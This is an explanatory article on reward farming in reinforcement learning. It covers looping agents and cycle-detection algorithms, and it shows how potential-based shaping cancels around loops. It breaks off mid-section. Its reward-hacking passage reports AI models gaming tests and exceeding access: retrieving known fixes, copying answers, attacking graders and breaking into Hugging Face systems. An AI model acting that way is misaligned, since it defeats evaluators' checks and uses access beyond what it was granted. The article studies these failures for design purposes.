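# Preventing agents from farming reward by going in circles

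## How a reward can pay an agent to go in circles

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, with numerical rewards. The agent acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, robot controllers and, in recent years, language models that write code. The training favors whatever behavior earns the most reward, which may not be the behavior the designer intended.

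One form of this mismatch can occur when a designer rewards progress. If the agent can undo its progress and make it again, or return to the place where it received the reward, it may collect more reward by repeating those moves than by finishing the task. Reward farming means collecting reward by repeating a sequence of moves that does not advance the intended task.

### States, policies and returns

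Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic setting as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses it to choose the next action. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard, or the position, speed and lean of a bicycle. A transition is the move from one state to the next. Transitions can be random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes this rule. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the agent can observe the whole state, which is often untrue in practice.

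A reward function assigns a number to each step. It may reward the agent for being in a state or for moving from one state to another, and the second kind is called a transition reward. Designers can write the function by hand or use a learned reward function, in which a model trained on human judgments, demonstrations or outcomes computes the reward.

What counts for the agent is the return, the total reward over time. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

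G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 delayed by 100 steps counts for about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Many tasks also have a terminal state, such as the end of a game or a bicycle's arrival at its destination. The agent cannot leave this state and earns nothing more once there. This matters for reward farming because an agent that completes its task gives up every reward it could have collected by carrying on.

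### Dirt removed and clean floors

Perhaps the plainest example of a reward that invites repetition is in a footnote to *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (Russell and Norvig, 1995). An agent has to vacuum a dirty floor, and a plausible measure of its performance is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. Russell and Norvig warn that "you often get what you ask for". A clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well, but the owner wants to measure how clean the floor is.

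Suppose the floor starts with five units of dirt and the agent earns 1 for each unit it removes. An agent that cleans the floor once and stops earns 5. An agent that dumps the dirt back out and cleans it up again earns another 5, and it can repeat this until the shift ends because it loses nothing for putting dirt back. If the agent instead earns 1 for every minute the floor is clean, dumping the dirt lowers its total reward, since the floor is dirty for part of every round.

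Designers might reward an agent for removing dirt because, as Russell and Norvig point out, weighing dirt is easier than judging the cleanliness of a floor. Another reason is speed of learning. An agent that starts out acting at random may almost never reach a distant goal, so a reward given only at the goal teaches it little. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, acknowledge that frequent rewards of this sort can produce useful behavior more quickly. They also quote an older warning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve those without achieving the real goal.

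### The bicycle, the football player and the boat

In the 1998 paper *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to learn to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because part of each circle led towards the goal and earned reward, while the rest brought no penalty. Later accounts, including that of Marklund and colleagues, often put the circles around the goal instead, but a rider on a perfect circle centered on the goal never gets any closer to it and would earn no reward.

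A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) passed on a similar story about football in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designers gave their agent a shaping reward for touching the ball, to teach it to gain possession. The agent learned to vibrate beside the ball, touching it as often as it could. Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that do not follow potential-based shaping. In potential-based shaping, each state is assigned a number, and the bonus for moving from one state to another is the new state's number, multiplied by the discount factor, minus the old state's number.

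*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on that paper, illustrates the bicycle's problem with a small numerical example. A short row of states leads to a goal. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, the final step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each ordinary step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent that goes forward and back gains 1 and ends up where it started. It could then go to the goal, but it never does, because another lap first would always add 1 to its total.

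*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which was part of an internal benchmark. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

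DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later described the targets as a shaping reward that had changed the optimal policy. That is a fair description of their effect, although in OpenAI's account the agent trained on the game's own score, with no added bonus. Loops are harder to foresee in the boat's case than in the vacuum cleaner's, because the game puts the targets back in the lagoon, whereas the cleaner has to undo its own work before it can be rewarded again.

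Loops of this type still turn up in old games. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on searching games in which rewards are rare, documents a new one in the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In one room of each level, an agent that carries a key and jumps from a rope into a skull platform loses the key and collects a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a delay, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the jump for another reward indefinitely. The researchers wrote a detector for that one bug. It discards a line of search if a positive reward arrives while the screen shows that room and a sudden burst of movement near the rope.

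### When a model computes the reward

OpenAI proposed several remedies after the boat race, including human feedback, and thought that a very small amount of it might have stopped the agent from going in circles. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested such a system on nine Atari games. The agent had no access to the score. It began by imitating expert play. An annotator then compared pairs of short clips from its games, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and marked the better one. From these choices, a neural network learned to give each screen a reward, so that the clip the annotator would probably choose had the larger total. In most runs the annotator was a program that consulted the true score, which allowed the researchers to run many experiments and check the learned reward against the real one.

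Normally the reward model kept learning while the agent trained. In one set of experiments, however, the researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent from scratch against it. In the games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning. The frozen model's predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed.

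The paper describes these behaviors only as exploits of loopholes and leaves the details to the accompanying videos. In Montezuma's Revenge, according to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbs to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stays there indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding, occasionally jumping and missing. In Hero, it repeatedly shoots at a spider without hitting it.

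The agent on the ladder collects reward without moving. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues took the screen as input but not the action, so it rewarded states rather than moves. When a rewarded state leads back to itself, the agent can farm the reward by staying there, which is the shortest possible loop. Rewarding states therefore protects the vacuum cleaner's owner only because a clean floor is the state the owner wants. A reward for a state halfway to the goal is as easy to farm as a reward for a transition.

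Marklund and colleagues attribute the learned reward for the ladder to the way people compare clips. Someone comparing two clips is likely to credit each one for what it seems about to lead to as well as for what happens in it. In their model, the appeal of a clip is the sum of its rewards plus the value of its last state, which is the reward a good player could expect from there on. The usual training method assumes that only the sum of rewards matters. Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant if the clips are single transitions from a shared starting state, the comparisons link up all the states, and the data are unlimited. With longer clips, the fitted reward is some mixture of reward and value. In either case, the model gives reward for being near the goal.

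They show with a three-state example that a small amount of this mixing can do harm. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, and each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε. It then enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal with a reward of M. From the goal it returns to the common state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns −1, the worst possible result. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Under this learned reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns only about 1.03. Staying earns more because the agent can collect the 5 at every step but can reach the goal only rarely.

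This account fits human judges well but the frozen Atari models less well, since those seem to have come from runs in which the annotator was a program that looked up the true score and did not consider what a clip might lead to. Ibarz and colleagues explain the behavior differently, saying that their models matched the true reward only roughly over short intervals, and that an agent can exploit badly timed rewards in some games. A comparison of two 25-step clips shows which clip was better but not which of its steps earned the points, so some of the credit for taking the key can easily go to the approach to it.

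In the same study, human annotators caused a related problem by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference produced what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior. The researchers had expected the preference to help in games where rewards are hard to find.

The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When it kept learning, annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's play. This defense works, but only after the exploit has appeared and only if someone recognizes it. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this limit with a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment asks the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If a learned reward model rewards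 each short abstention, and a cured patient stops coming, the policy with the highest reward may be to repeat the first exercise forever. The provider would surely notice and fix that, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own fix.

### Reward farming and other kinds of reward hacking

Reward farming is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learned rewards, distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. An agent games a reward by exploiting a mistake in what the reward function rewards. It tampers by interfering with the feedback that trains the reward model, the model's observations, the code that runs it or the memory that stores the result.

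The boat in the lagoon is a case of gaming, since the game counted its points correctly. It is also farming, because the points came from repetition. Plenty of gaming involves no repetition. *Maco-RL* (2026), a November paper on training AI agents across several kinds of task, reports how models exploited their programming environments. On one task, the model looked up the official repair in the project's stored version history, then edited the faulty function to match. Other models copied finished code from a build folder or a parallel source directory. The researchers removed these leaks. They also isolated and restored the protected test files so that an agent's changes to them could not affect its final score. Copying the answer is gaming and rewriting the tests would be tampering, but neither is farming, because a solved task is rewarded only once, however the agent solved it.

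Most recorded cheating by frontier models is now of this one-time kind. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists the circling boat among the early examples of simple exploits. The recent examples are agents that hard-code answers to automated tests, hunt for answer keys and attack the software that grades them. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. The company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of programming problems, and the auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful solutions, Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems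 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. None of these cases involved collecting the same reward repeatedly.

One likely reason is how such tasks are rewarded. If the only reward comes when the finished program passes its tests, an agent gains nothing by undoing a correct step and repeating it. The incentive returns as soon as a designer rewards individual steps, and designers still have reason to do so, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives an agent little to learn from. A designer could look for loops and close them one at a time, as the researchers did with the skull platform in Montezuma's Revenge. It would be better to choose a form of reward under which an agent never gains by going in circles.

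## When a loop is profitable

A designer has to know which loops are profitable before choosing such a reward. A cycle, or loop, is a sequence of transitions that ends in the state where it began, and its length is the number of transitions in one lap. The length can be one, as it was for the agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge.

In a finite environment without randomness, every fixed policy ends in a loop, so choosing a policy means choosing a loop and a path to it. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025) describes the agent's route as a lasso. The agent moves through new states until it reaches one it has already visited. Because its policy picks the same action there as before, it then repeats the same cycle forever. An agent that completes its task also fits this description if the goal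 counts as a state that leads back to itself with a reward of 0.

### Measuring a loop

The simplest measure is the cycle sum, the total reward for one lap. If the rewards along a loop of length L are r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_L, the cycle sum is

C = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L

Loops of different lengths can be compared by their average reward per step, C/L, which is the cycle sum divided by the number of steps. A loop with a cycle sum of 10 over 100 steps averages 0.1, while a loop with a cycle sum of 1 over two steps averages 0.5. An agent that runs forever and maximizes its long-run average should pick the loop with the highest average. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that some loop with the best possible average passes through no state twice in a lap, so the agent never needs a more complicated one. For example, a figure of eight consists of two smaller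 loops, and its average lies between theirs, so the better of the two does at least as well on its own.

With discounting, the reward for one lap is

D = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−1) r_L

The second lap starts L steps later, so it adds γ^L D. The third adds γ^(2L) D, and so on. Repeating the loop forever is worth

D + γ^L D + γ^(2L) D + … = D/(1 − γ^L)

When γ is close to 1, the discounted return from repeating a loop forever is roughly the loop's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so the agent ranks loops almost entirely by their average reward per step.

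Small bonuses can add up to a lot under this formula. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) work out a case in which an agent has to find a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. It earns a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrinks and loses nothing when that distance grows. One step closer is worth at most 0.118. Stepping forward, turning around, stepping back and turning around again takes six actions, so with γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth up to about 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or 2.0. Reaching the goal pays at most 1, and the bonuses along a direct route add about 1 more before discounting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 agents with this bonus, and none learned the task.

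### A delivery robot

A smaller example shows exactly when looping earns more than finishing. A robot has to carry a parcel from Start through Middle to Goal. It earns 1 for moving from Start to Middle, because that is progress, and 5 for moving from Middle to Goal, which ends the episode. It can also move back from Middle to Start, which earns 0.

The loop from Start to Middle and back has two steps, a cycle sum of 1 and an average reward of 0.5 per step. The discounted reward for a lap is 1 + γ × 0 = 1, so looping forever is worth 1/(1 − γ²). Going straight to the goal is worth 1 + 5γ.

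| Discount factor | Looping forever | Finishing at once | Goal reward above which finishing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 4.74 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 5.75 | 9.74 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 5.95 | 49.75 |

At γ = 0.9 the robot does better by delivering the parcel, but at γ = 0.95 it does better by never delivering it. The two options give equal returns when 5γ² + γ − 5 = 0, or γ ≈ 0.905. Raising the discount factor usually helps an agent pursue distant goals, but here it favors the loop, because the loop gives reward repeatedly, while the goal gives it only once.

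The last column of the table shows how large the goal reward would have to be to stop the robot from looping. At Middle, the robot can take the goal reward or go back and keep looping, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²) from there. That value grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no fixed goal reward prevents looping for every discount factor.

The robot could also do a few laps and then deliver the parcel, but with discounting this is never the best plan. The value of n laps followed by delivery is

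(1 − γ^(2n)) × (value of looping) + γ^(2n) × (value of finishing)

This is a weighted average of the two original options, so it cannot beat the better one. With a deadline and no discounting, however, the robot does best by delivering the parcel as late as the deadline allows. If it has 100 steps, its best plan is to do 49 laps and deliver the parcel with the last two steps, for a total of 55 instead of 6.

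The switch at 0.905 is an example of a general result. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite environment has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which any optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. For the delivery robot, the optimal policy above this threshold is to loop. The threshold depends on the rewards, and a goal reward of 50 would raise it to about 0.990. Larger environments have no such simple equation for the threshold, and mathematicians are still tightening the general bounds on it, most recently in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026).

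### A test for positive loops

Without discounting, an exact test shows whether any loop in an environment has a positive sum.

Theorem: in a finite environment, no cycle has a positive sum if and only if some function Φ, which gives every state one number, satisfies

r(s, s′) ≤ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every transition from a state s to a state s′.

The function Φ is a potential, which can be pictured as height. The reward for a move is then at most the height gained, so a downhill move carries a penalty at least as large as the height lost. *Paths and Flows*, the first part of Alexander Schrijver's textbook *Combinatorial Optimization*, credits the theorem to Gallai, who published it in 1958. Gallai's version is about networks whose links have lengths, and it rules out loops of negative length. Treating each reward as a length with its sign reversed gives the version above. Economists use the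 same theorem to show when a set of prices allows no guaranteed profit.

To prove the first direction, suppose a suitable Φ exists and add up the inequality over all the transitions of a loop. On the right-hand side, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. The potentials therefore cancel, and the cycle sum is at most 0.

Now suppose that no loop has a positive sum. Define Φ(s) as the highest total reward of any path that ends at s, wherever it starts, and count the path with no steps as having a total of 0. This maximum exists. If a path contains a loop, cutting the loop out cannot lower the total, so only paths without loops matter, and a finite environment has finitely many of those. Take any transition from s to s′. The best path to s followed by this transition is a path to s′, and the best path to s′ must be at least as good:

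Φ(s′) ≥ Φ(s) + r(s, s′)

Moving Φ(s) to the other side gives the inequality in the theorem.

The delivery robot fails the test because its rewards place contradictory requirements on Φ. The reward of 1 for moving from Start to Middle requires Φ(Middle) to be at least 1 higher than Φ(Start), but the reward of 0 for the trip back requires Φ(Start) to be at least as high as Φ(Middle). If the trip back has a reward of −1 instead, the cycle sum is 0 and the best-path totals give Φ(Start) = 0, Φ(Middle) = 1 and Φ(Goal) = 6. All three transitions then satisfy the condition with equality. If the trip back has a reward of −2, the same potentials still work, and the robot loses 1 in every lap.

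A potential also limits the reward an agent can collect without closing a loop. The total reward along any path is at most Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so it never exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest potentials in the environment. This matters for problems such as the bicycle, where a rider can circle for hours without returning to exactly the same position, speed and lean. If a bounded potential exists, the rider cannot collect unlimited reward this way.

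### Why discounting makes the test useless

One might expect a similar test to work with discounting, with the condition

r(s, s′) ≤ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

However, every reward function with bounded rewards passes this test, whatever loops it contains. Let V*(s) be the highest discounted return that the agent can get from state s. The agent could take the transition to s′ and behave optimally from there, so V*(s) must be at least r(s, s′) + γV*(s′). Rearranging gives r(s, s′) ≤ V*(s) − γV*(s′), which is the condition above with Φ = −V*. This potential always exists because discounting keeps V* finite. *Improved Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* (2021) relies on the same fact, that the system of inequalities always has a bounded solution when the discount factors lie strictly between 0 and 1.

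The original delivery robot passes the discounted test at γ = 0.95 even though its best policy is to loop forever. Its values are V*(Start) = 10.26, V*(Middle) = 9.74 and V*(Goal) = 0, so the test allows rewards of up to 1 for moving to Middle, 0 for going back and 9.74 for moving to Goal. The actual rewards are 1, 0 and 5. The test doesn't rule out profitable loops because adding up its inequality around a loop, with each step properly discounted, gives only D/(1 − γ^L) ≤ V*(s). This means that looping is worth no more than the best policy, which is true even when looping is the best policy.

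With discounting, the sign of the cycle sum is not a reliable guide either. At γ = 0.9, the robot ignores a loop with a positive sum. A loop with a negative sum can also have a positive value if its rewards come before its penalties. Suppose the robot gains 1 for moving to Middle and loses 1.02 for going back. The cycle sum is −0.02, but at γ = 0.95 a lap is worth 1 − 0.95 × 1.02 = 0.031, and repeating it forever is worth about 0.32. Delivering the parcel is worth far more, 5.75, so the loop does no harm.

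With discounting, then, a loop is profitable if its value is higher than the return for doing the task from the same state, under the same reward function. The designer checks this for the best loop from each state the agent can reach. This test requires more information than the theorem does, because someone has to specify what doing the task means.

### Searching for loops

If a designer can list every state and transition, standard algorithms will find the positive loops. The Bellman–Ford method, which dates from the 1950s, starts with a total of 0 for the starting state. In each round it checks every transition and records the best total for reaching each state with one more step. For the delivery robot, the first round gives Middle a total of 1. The second gives Goal a total of 6 and raises Start from 0 to 1, through the trip back. The third raises Middle to 2. With only three states,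 a three-step route must visit one of them twice, so the improvement must come from the loop. In general, if an environment has n states and the nth round still improves some total, a positive loop exists, and the designer can find it by tracing the improved route backwards. If nothing improves, no positive loop is reachable from the starting state.

If every state starts with a total of 0, the same method also produces the potential for the theorem. In both uses, the number of operations is proportional to n times m, where n is the number of states and m is the number of transitions. For 10,000 states with four moves each, this is about 400 million simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

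Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm finds the best average reward per step in about the same time. Let F_k(v) be the highest total of any route with exactly k steps that ends at state v. Har-Peled (2018), in *Network Flow V*, proves the formula for costs. For rewards, the best average is the largest value, over all states v, of

the minimum over k = 0, …, n − 1 of (F_n(v) − F_k(v))/(n − k)

For the state Middle, F₀, F₁, F₂ and F₃ are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The three fractions are 2/3, 1/2 and 1, so the minimum is 1/2. The minimum for each of the other two states is 0. The best average is therefore 1/2, the average of the robot's loop.

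This number is also the smallest penalty per step that stops every loop from having a positive sum. With a penalty of 0.5 per move, the robot's loop earns nothing. Eugene Lawler's older method uses this connection. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) describes it as a binary search for the average, in which a loop detector determines whether each guess is too high or too low. However, an agent penalized for every step may prefer any quick ending, including a crash.

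Finding the highest-reward route that finishes the task without repeating a state can be much harder than finding the loops. *Paths and Flows* proves that this problem is NP-complete when positive loops are allowed, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. To compare looping with doing the task, a designer can instead score a known good way of doing the task, such as a demonstration.

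The larger difficulty is that most environments have too many states to list. A robot with 20 joints, each with 100 possible positions, has 10⁴⁰ states, even without counting the objects around it. A designer can run the agent and look for loops in its behavior, but this can only reveal profitable loops, not prove that there are none.

Profitable loops are a bigger problem when the reward function is learned. A neural network gives a reward for any transition, but there is no list of transitions to check for loops, and the network's errors create new profitable ones. Suppose the true rewards for every back-and-forth move sum to 0, and the network is as likely to overestimate that sum as to underestimate it. Then about half of these two-step loops have a positive sum under the learned reward, and training pushes the agent towards those with the highest sums.

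Because of randomness, an agent cannot always be sure of returning to where it started. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces loops with end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and keep moving from any state to any other. An end component is "pumping" if some policy makes the total reward grow without limit with probability 1. The paper shows that this happens exactly when the highest expected average reward in the component is positive, which linear programming can check in polynomial time.

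An agent can also profit from a component whose average reward is 0. Suppose a loop pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The total swings up and down without limit, so an agent that keeps track of it can play until it is ahead by any chosen amount and only then go to its goal. Baier and colleagues call such components "gambling" and prove that checking for them is NP-complete in general, although it takes polynomial time when the best average is already known to be 0. A fixed deadline removes this advantage, because the expected gain from a limited number of fair bets is 0.

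### Loops that belong to the task

A loop that gives a reward only some of the time can still be profitable. Suppose the delivery robot earns its reward of 1 for reaching Middle only with probability p. At γ = 0.95, looping is worth 10.26p on average and finishing is worth p + 4.75, so looping is better when p is above about 0.51. At γ = 0.99, it is better when p is above about 0.10. A risk of losing all future reward makes looping less profitable. If the reward for reaching Middle is certain but the robot may break down on each trip back, the chance of surviving acts like an extra discount. At γ = 0.95, finishing becomes the better choice once the breakdown risk reaches about 8.5 percent per trip. The definition covers these cases unchanged, as long as it uses expected rewards.

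Some tasks require an agent to retreat before it can advance. If the robot has to go back to Start for a key, it passes through the same places twice, but having the key puts it in a different state, so its trip is not a loop in the relevant sense. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play Pokémon Red, penalizes the agent slightly when it has visited a tile more than three times in an episode and more heavily after more than five visits. It also penalizes repeating patterns of button presses and repeated returns to the same small area. The visit penalties can miss the distinction between backtracking and looping because the counter records only the agent's position on the map. An agent that crosses a tile for the sixth time, now carrying an item that opens the way forward, receives the same penalty as one that is wandering in circles.

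Counting full states instead of positions solves the problem in an environment without randomness. The shortest route to a goal never visits the same full state twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter, so a competent agent can avoid a penalty for exact repeats without taking a longer route. But when actions can fail, the penalty would teach an agent to give up when it should try again. For example, an agent pushing a door that opens one time in ten has to return to the same state after each failed push.

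Rewarding agents for standing still does not always severely reduce their performance. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect evidence from images and compared two rewards. One rewarded changes in verified progress, and the other gave a reward at every step for all verified progress so far. Under the second, an agent that verified a subgoal early was rewarded for it again at each remaining step, so waiting was a loop with a positive total reward. Agents trained this way had a task completion rate only 3.2 percentage points lower than those trained with the first reward. The damage was probably limited because the loop gave the most reward in states where most of the work was already done.

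A patrol robot's task is to go in circles. Suppose a robot guards four checkpoints, earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a checkpoint, and takes ten minutes to complete a tour. The tour is a loop with a cycle sum of 4 and an average reward of 0.4 per minute, and the owner wants the robot to repeat it forever. But if two of the checkpoints are one minute apart, the robot can shuttle between them and earn 1 per minute. Both loops have positive sums, so a rule that bans positive loops would ban both, while choosing the loop with the higher average would favor shuttling over the full patrol.

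The owner could instead reward the robot at each checkpoint for the number of minutes since its last visit there. Shuttling then earns 2 per minute, because each arrival earns 2, and the full tour earns 4 per minute, because each of its four arrivals earns 10. This favors the tour but does not reward a faster one, since a tour that took 20 minutes would also earn 4 per minute. Baier and colleagues also study requirements that an agent return to certain states infinitely often while its running total meets a limit. Such a requirement describes a patrol better than a requirement to reach a goal quickly does.

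A profitable loop is therefore a fault only if it conflicts with the intended task. The rewards and transitions determine how profitable a loop is, but not whether anyone wants the agent to take it. A designer who does not want the loop can change the reward or the environment, the two kinds of repair that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes for reward hacking in general. For the delivery robot, that could mean adding a penalty of 1 for the trip back to Start, or a door that locks behind the robot when it reaches Middle.

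## Potential-based rewards and why they cancel around a loop

A penalty of 1 for the trip back to Start would close the delivery robot's loop, but a designer who cannot list every loop cannot set such penalties by hand. Potential-based shaping sets them automatically, from a potential Φ such as the estimated fraction of the task that is complete or the distance to the goal with a minus sign. In the form that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

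F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives this bonus on top of the task reward, which rewards what the designer wants. A move that raises the potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size.

### Adding up the bonuses

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its return discounts the second bonus by γ and the third by γ², so the three bonuses contribute

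γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). This cancellation is called telescoping. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0 as the run gets longer, so over an endless run the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy collects the same total bonus. The cancellation happens on each path, so it also holds when transitions are random.

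The bonus here is defined by an equation, so adding it up gives the exact total, whereas adding up the discounted inequality in the previous section gave only an upper limit on the value of a loop.

For one lap of a loop with L steps that starts and ends at s₀, the total discounted shaping reward is (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), which is 0 only if there is no discounting or Φ(s₀) is 0. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single steps of a loop can earn positive bonuses, and so can a whole lap if the potentials are negative. With γ = 0.99, a six-step loop from a state with a potential of −1 earns about 0.06 in one lap, and repeating it forever earns 1 in total. However, an agent that goes from that state to a goal with a potential of 0 also earns exactly 1 in bonuses, so looping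 gives it no advantage.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a task reward of 5 for reaching Goal and 0 for everything else. The potentials Φ(Start) = 0, Φ(Middle) = 1 and Φ(Goal) = 0 replace the reward of 1 for moving to Middle, which caused the looping. With γ = 0.95, the robot earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95 for moving from Start to Middle and 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1 for going back, so a lap is worth 0.95 + 0.95 × (−1) = 0. Moving from Middle to Goal earns 5 − 1 = 4, so going straight to Goal is worth 0.95 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.75. These totals are the same without shaping, when a lap is worth 0 and going straight to Goal is worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. Under the old reward, looping forever was worth 10.26 and going straight to Goal only 5.75.

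The two sets of values are equal because Start has a potential of 0. From Middle, finishing is worth 4 with shaping and 5 without, while looping forever is worth −1 with shaping and 0 without. Shaping lowers both by Φ(Middle) = 1, so the gap between them stays the same.

### Both halves of the theorem

What holds for the robot at Middle holds for every state. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return that the agent can get if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to

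Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted number is the same for every action in the state, so the best action remains the best. Adding a potential-based bonus therefore leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This property is called policy invariance, and it is the half of the 1999 theorem that designers usually rely on. The ranking of all other policies stays the same too. Policy invariance holds even if the potential is inaccurate. A potential that is highest in the corner farthest from the goal still preserves the optimal policies, although it may well slow down learning.

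Because of policy invariance, a potential-based bonus preserves the optimal policies even when they are bad. If the task reward already makes a loop worthwhile, the bonus cannot change that. Adding such a bonus to the score in the boat-racing game would have left circling in the lagoon just as attractive relative to finishing the race.

The other half of the theorem is that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment. Suppose a designer picks some bonus F without knowing how the environment works. Let End be a state in which the agent collects nothing more, and define Φ(s) as −F(s, End), with Φ(End) = 0. If F is not potential-based, there must be two states s₁ and s₂ for which F(s₁, s₂) differs from γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). It follows that

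F(s₁, End) ≠ F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, End)

The total bonus for going straight from s₁ to End differs by some amount d from the total bonus for going by way of s₂. If these are the only two routes, and the task reward is d/2 higher on the route with the smaller bonus, then adding the bonus reverses the agent's choice.

In Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem, this half applies only when the designer assumes nothing about the transitions or the task reward, and it still allows multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. With γ = 0.9, for example, the delivery robot's original reward of 1 for reaching Middle was harmless because delivering the parcel was still worth more than looping, but the designer could know that only by calculating both values.

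### The potential as a first guess

A result about Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, gives another way to understand the theorem. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimated return, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the Q-value for the action it just took part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward it received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the state it reached. The starting values in the table are often 0.

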